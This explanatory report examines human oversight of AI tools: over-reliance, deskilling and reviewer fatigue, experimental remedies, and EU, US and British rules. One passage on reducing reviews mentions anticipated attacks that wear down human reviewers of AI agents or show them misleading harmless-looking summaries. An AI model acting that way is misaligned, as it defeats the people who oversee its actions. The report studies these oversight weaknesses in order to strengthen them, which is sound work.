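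In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard found that people over-relied on AI less with designs like these than when a recommendation and explanation always appeared. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) notes two drawbacks of the earlier results. The designs most helped people who already enjoyed effortful thinking, and how well people performed had to be traded off against how much they liked the design.

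In the heart-sound experiment, however, physicians who answered first did no better than those who saw the AI's answer straight away. Answering first also takes time, and it can't correct a bad proxy if the person relies on the same proxy. Mitchell and colleagues recommend answering first partly because it leaves a record of what the reviewer thought.

### Changing when the advice appears

Buçinca and colleagues then tried varying the help from case to case. Participants read about a fictitious person and chose the better of two sets of exercises for them. For each question, the software could show a recommendation with an explanation, show the explanation alone, offer advice on request or give no help. It learned which to choose from data on 142 earlier participants, through *reinforcement learning*, a method that favours actions that led to higher rewards in the past. One version was trained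 to maximise correct answers and another to maximise scores on a later test without AI.

The researchers tested these versions in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. In both, people using the accuracy version made better decisions than people who always saw a recommendation and explanation. In the first experiment, those who enjoyed effortful thinking got 75% of questions right with the accuracy version, compared with 71% for the AI alone and 59% for people alone. The experiments compared the method with only three alternatives, none of which adapted to the person or the case, so they don't support the claim by Harvard's engineering school that it improved performance more than any other type of AI support in use today.

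The accuracy version worked largely by withholding advice when the AI was wrong. In live use, the correct answers aren't known in advance, so the tool would have to withhold advice based on its own estimate of uncertainty, and its confident mistakes would still reach the user. Offering advice on request has a different weakness, because users who don't open the advice miss it even when the AI is right. In the earlier data, people who enjoyed effortful thinking opened the advice 52% of the time, but others did so only 21% of the time, which came close to having no advice at all.

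Skill was harder to improve than accuracy. In the first experiment, people less inclined to effortful thinking scored higher on the final test after using the learning version than after using the accuracy version. The larger experiment did not repeat this result. It found that people in this group learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but they also over-relied on the AI more. A design that protects skill may therefore do little to prevent over-reliance.

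The participants were online volunteers and paid recruits. A typical session in the larger experiment lasted about 14 minutes. Varying the display might also slow habituation, but testing that would take weeks of use.

### Scheduled unaided work

Regular work without the tool is mainly a remedy for deskilling. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it, along with moving staff between aided and unaided versions of the same task, but their position paper doesn't test either idea. The colonoscopy studies provide some indirect evidence. Doctors in both Poland and Japan kept doing some examinations without the software, and their unaided detection fell in Poland but not in Japan. Other changes could explain the Polish decline, so it is unclear from these studies whether regular unaided work is enough to protect skill.

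Unaided practice probably works better when people find out how well they did, as in the radiotherapy team's weekly bet. It also takes time. If the claims handler with 105 claims a day decided 5% of them unaided, at 12 minutes each instead of four, those claims would take about 40 minutes longer. Unless the insurer reduced the caseload, the handler would have less time for the other claims.

### Feedback on outcomes

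Showing people the outcomes of their decisions could help with both narrow metrics and misplaced trust. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas and colleagues tested whether physicians could use such feedback to discover that an AI was wrong. They recruited 241 self-reported doctors through the survey platform Prolific and analysed answers from the 223 who passed attention checks, 105 in one experiment and 118 in the other.

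Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive, but the drug worked no better in one group than in the other. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

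| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with and without the drug | 70% and 20% | 70% and 70% |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| Share treated, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 78% |
| Share treated, "less sensitive" | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

The AI's labels changed what the physicians did and what they believed afterwards. In the second experiment, the physicians also judged a useless drug fairly effective, even for patients the AI had labelled less sensitive.

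The physicians' own treatment decisions made the feedback harder to interpret. In Experiment 1, at the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others. The first group recovered more often only because more of them received the drug, but the difference seems to confirm the label. To find the error, a physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

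This can't be the whole explanation, because the ratings still differed by 20 points in Experiment 2, where the drug had no effect and both groups should have recovered at the same rate. A typical physician in that experiment saw about 16 treated "highly sensitive" patients recover and only about five untreated ones. The 16 recoveries look impressive unless the physician also notices that the untreated patients recovered at about the same rate.

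Because every participant saw AI labels, the experiments can't show whether labels from a colleague would have misled physicians just as much, or whether physicians would have overrated the useless drug without any labels. Vinas and colleagues accept that trusting the labels may have been reasonable, since the physicians had no experience of the disease and didn't know whether anyone had validated the AI. In Experiment 1, physicians' attitudes to AI did not significantly predict how they treated patients, so choosing sceptical reviewers may not help much. However, a sample of 105 could miss a modest effect.

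The physicians received an outcome for every patient within seconds, which is far better feedback than most reviewers get. Sending staff individual outcomes is therefore unlikely to be enough. An organisation could instead give them recovery rates for treated and untreated patients under each label, so that staff don't have to compare them from memory. If nearly everyone with one label receives the same treatment, the organisation will also need a safe way to find out what happens to such patients without it. The experiments did not test these changes.

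### Fewer reviews and more time for each

Asking people to review fewer cases should slow habituation and leave more time for each check. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes that an AI agent continue on its own while it stays within declared limits. It would stop for human review at points chosen beforehand, or when the coordinating software detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. Reviews can also take different forms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an Amazon system in which a person either confirms a simple action or takes back control to change its details.

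The evidence that reviewers would pay more attention to each prompt if there were fewer is mostly observational. In the permission-prompt study, testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so removing routine prompts would not have been enough. The Singapore Consensus also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. Fewer prompts may help against the first kind, but a well-rested reviewer can still believe a false summary.

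Setting aside time for checking addresses a different cause of failure, the time and effort a check takes. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) gives two examples of what happens without that time. It was published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared tax and welfare records to find overpayments, many employees issued the automated debt notices without proper review, under targets that favoured volume over accuracy. In Poland, job centre advisers could override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, but they had heavy workloads and little training. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

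Extra time would have helped the Polish advisers only if their managers had also let them disagree. More time may not prevent over-reliance, since the pathologists gave way to wrong advice equally often with and without a countdown. The EDPS also describes an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow a system designed to be fair than an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests first. An organisation therefore has to change what it rewards as well as how much time it allows for each case.

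### Strengthening review, replacing it or refusing the tool

Mitchell and colleagues want to strengthen human review. They argue that nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong, so testing before deployment can't replace a person who follows its work. Many of their remedies, including breaks, rotation, audits and planted errors, still work when a tired reviewer doesn't notice that their judgement has slipped. They would also bar anyone who benefits from approval from being the reviewer. They acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the results to judge performance.

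Adding a second reviewer can also strengthen review. If two reviewers each miss 25% of errors independently, both will miss about 6%. The EDPS notes that a second reviewer who can't see the first decision is less likely to be influenced by it. Even then, the real figure would be above 6% if both reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of errors.

Others would replace routine review with automatic checks. According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft argued in a US government consultation that people should review only higher-impact or uncertain actions. The best argument for this is that a person who approves nearly everything provides little protection, and fatigue doesn't affect automatic checks.

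Suppose 1,000 decisions contain 20 errors that break a written rule and five that only someone who knew the case would notice. Careless reviewers who look at every decision catch a fifth of each kind, so 20 of the 25 errors get through. An automatic check that catches 18 of the rule-breaking errors lets seven through, even if nobody finds the other five. That is a large improvement unless those five do much more harm than the rest. Staff could use the time saved to look for them, but would need some way of knowing where to look.

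A third group would not use a tool where effective review is impossible. Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argued in 2022 that people often can't provide the oversight that policies expect, so requiring it can make a flawed tool seem acceptable. He proposed that public bodies first justify using a tool and show that the planned oversight works, then seek democratic approval. The EDPS also warns against relying on people to make up for a defective system. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsuitable cancer treatments. Watson's providers assumed that doctors would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge it.

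However, refusing a tool leaves people to make their own mistakes. Penda Health's officers made fewer errors with AI Consult even though they ignored some of its good advice. Some tools may do better than unaided staff even if nobody reviews their output, so poor review is not always a reason to refuse a tool. Refusal makes most sense when a tool is acceptable only if people catch its errors, and tests show that they don't. An organisation can test this by planting errors. If trained reviewers with enough time still miss most of them, it shouldn't count on human review to make the tool safe.

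### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on the *providers* that develop high-risk AI systems and the *deployers* that use them at work. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including many tools for recruitment, credit, public services and the courts. According to the National Law Review, a separate category under Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

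According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable the people assigned to oversee a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

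The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' duties. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. If they have reason to think a system presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

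These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The amendment may also narrow the duties for some products. A new clause, shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the Commission limit certain requirements, including Article 14, where product law gives equal or better protection. The clause does not cover Article 26. A duty to train staff in using AI already applies, but the amendment weakened it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, organisations must now support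 staff in learning about AI but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

EU data protection law already restricts important decisions made solely by automated means, so *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* goes too far when it argues that until late 2027 only contracts will determine whether human review is real. The paper also stresses that Article 14 requires a person who can override the system, not just one who is present. A claims screen with no way to reject a recommendation would fail that requirement, but a screen with a reject button could meet it even if the handler never used the button.

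The table shows which duties could reveal the failures.

| Duty under the Act | What it could reveal | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Make override and awareness of bias possible | None of the failures directly | No test of what reviewers catch |
| Assign competent people with authority | None of the failures directly | A qualified person can still approve everything |
| Monitor use according to the instructions | Role change, proxy failure or habituation, if the instructions cover them | Instructions may cover only technical faults |
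| Keep automatic logs | Role change or habituation, if logs record people's responses | Early logs may be gone before a slow decline shows |
| Provider's monitoring after sale | Proxy failure, if the provider collects outcomes | Customers may not share outcomes |
| Report serious incidents | Individual cases of serious harm | Gradual declines and small harms |

Six months of logs may not be enough to detect habituation. If a deployer deletes its logs after this minimum period and investigates a year later, it will have no record of how carefully staff checked the tool in its first month. Article 26 also requires deployers who control the input data to ensure that it is relevant and representative. This requirement would not have caught the health-cost tool's main fault, which was in the outcome it predicted rather than the data it used.

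Much will depend on the guidance on providers' monitoring plans, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Commission could use it to ask providers to collect evidence on reliance and outcomes as well as technical faults. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it remains difficult to set clear standards for effective oversight or for a reviewer's awareness of automation bias.

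### The EDPS's stricter definition

The EDPS calls oversight *meaningful* when a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and *effective* when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. Drawing on research by Sterz and colleagues, it says effective oversight requires a reviewer who has a way to intervene, enough information, real freedom to disagree and intentions that suit the role.

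An organisation can't meet these definitions just by naming a reviewer. It has to compare decisions made with and without the reviewer, which would help reveal both role change and habituation. The EDPS suggests auditing how far people depend on the system, whether they should answer first and whether they have enough time. It cites an audit of a Spanish system for assessing domestic violence risk, where police followed the recommendation 95% of the time. Like any agreement rate, that figure is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove over-reliance.

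The EDPS says that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is making the decisions and design oversight accordingly. This addresses role change because it is based on what people do rather than on their job descriptions. The EDPS document offers practical advice, not a legal interpretation, so organisations don't have to follow its definitions.

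### Medical AI in the United States and Britain

US and British rules on monitoring medical AI concentrate on the product and on harm to patients. US manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a medical device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and hospitals have narrower reporting duties. These duties can cover user error, so they could apply to a death after a doctor accepted a wrong recommendation from an AI, but someone first has to recognise that the AI played a part.

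Some decision-support software falls outside these rules. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed it from the legal definition of a medical device, partly on the condition that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Like Article 14, this condition concerns clinicians' ability and does not address how often they use it.

In Great Britain, regulations that took effect in June 2025 require manufacturers to collect and review evidence on medical devices in use, including software classed as a device, and to report serious incidents to the regulator. This evidence could reveal a proxy failure if the manufacturer compares the tool's predictions with patients' health. In 2025, neither country's rules required hospitals to test how often their clinicians caught an AI's mistakes.
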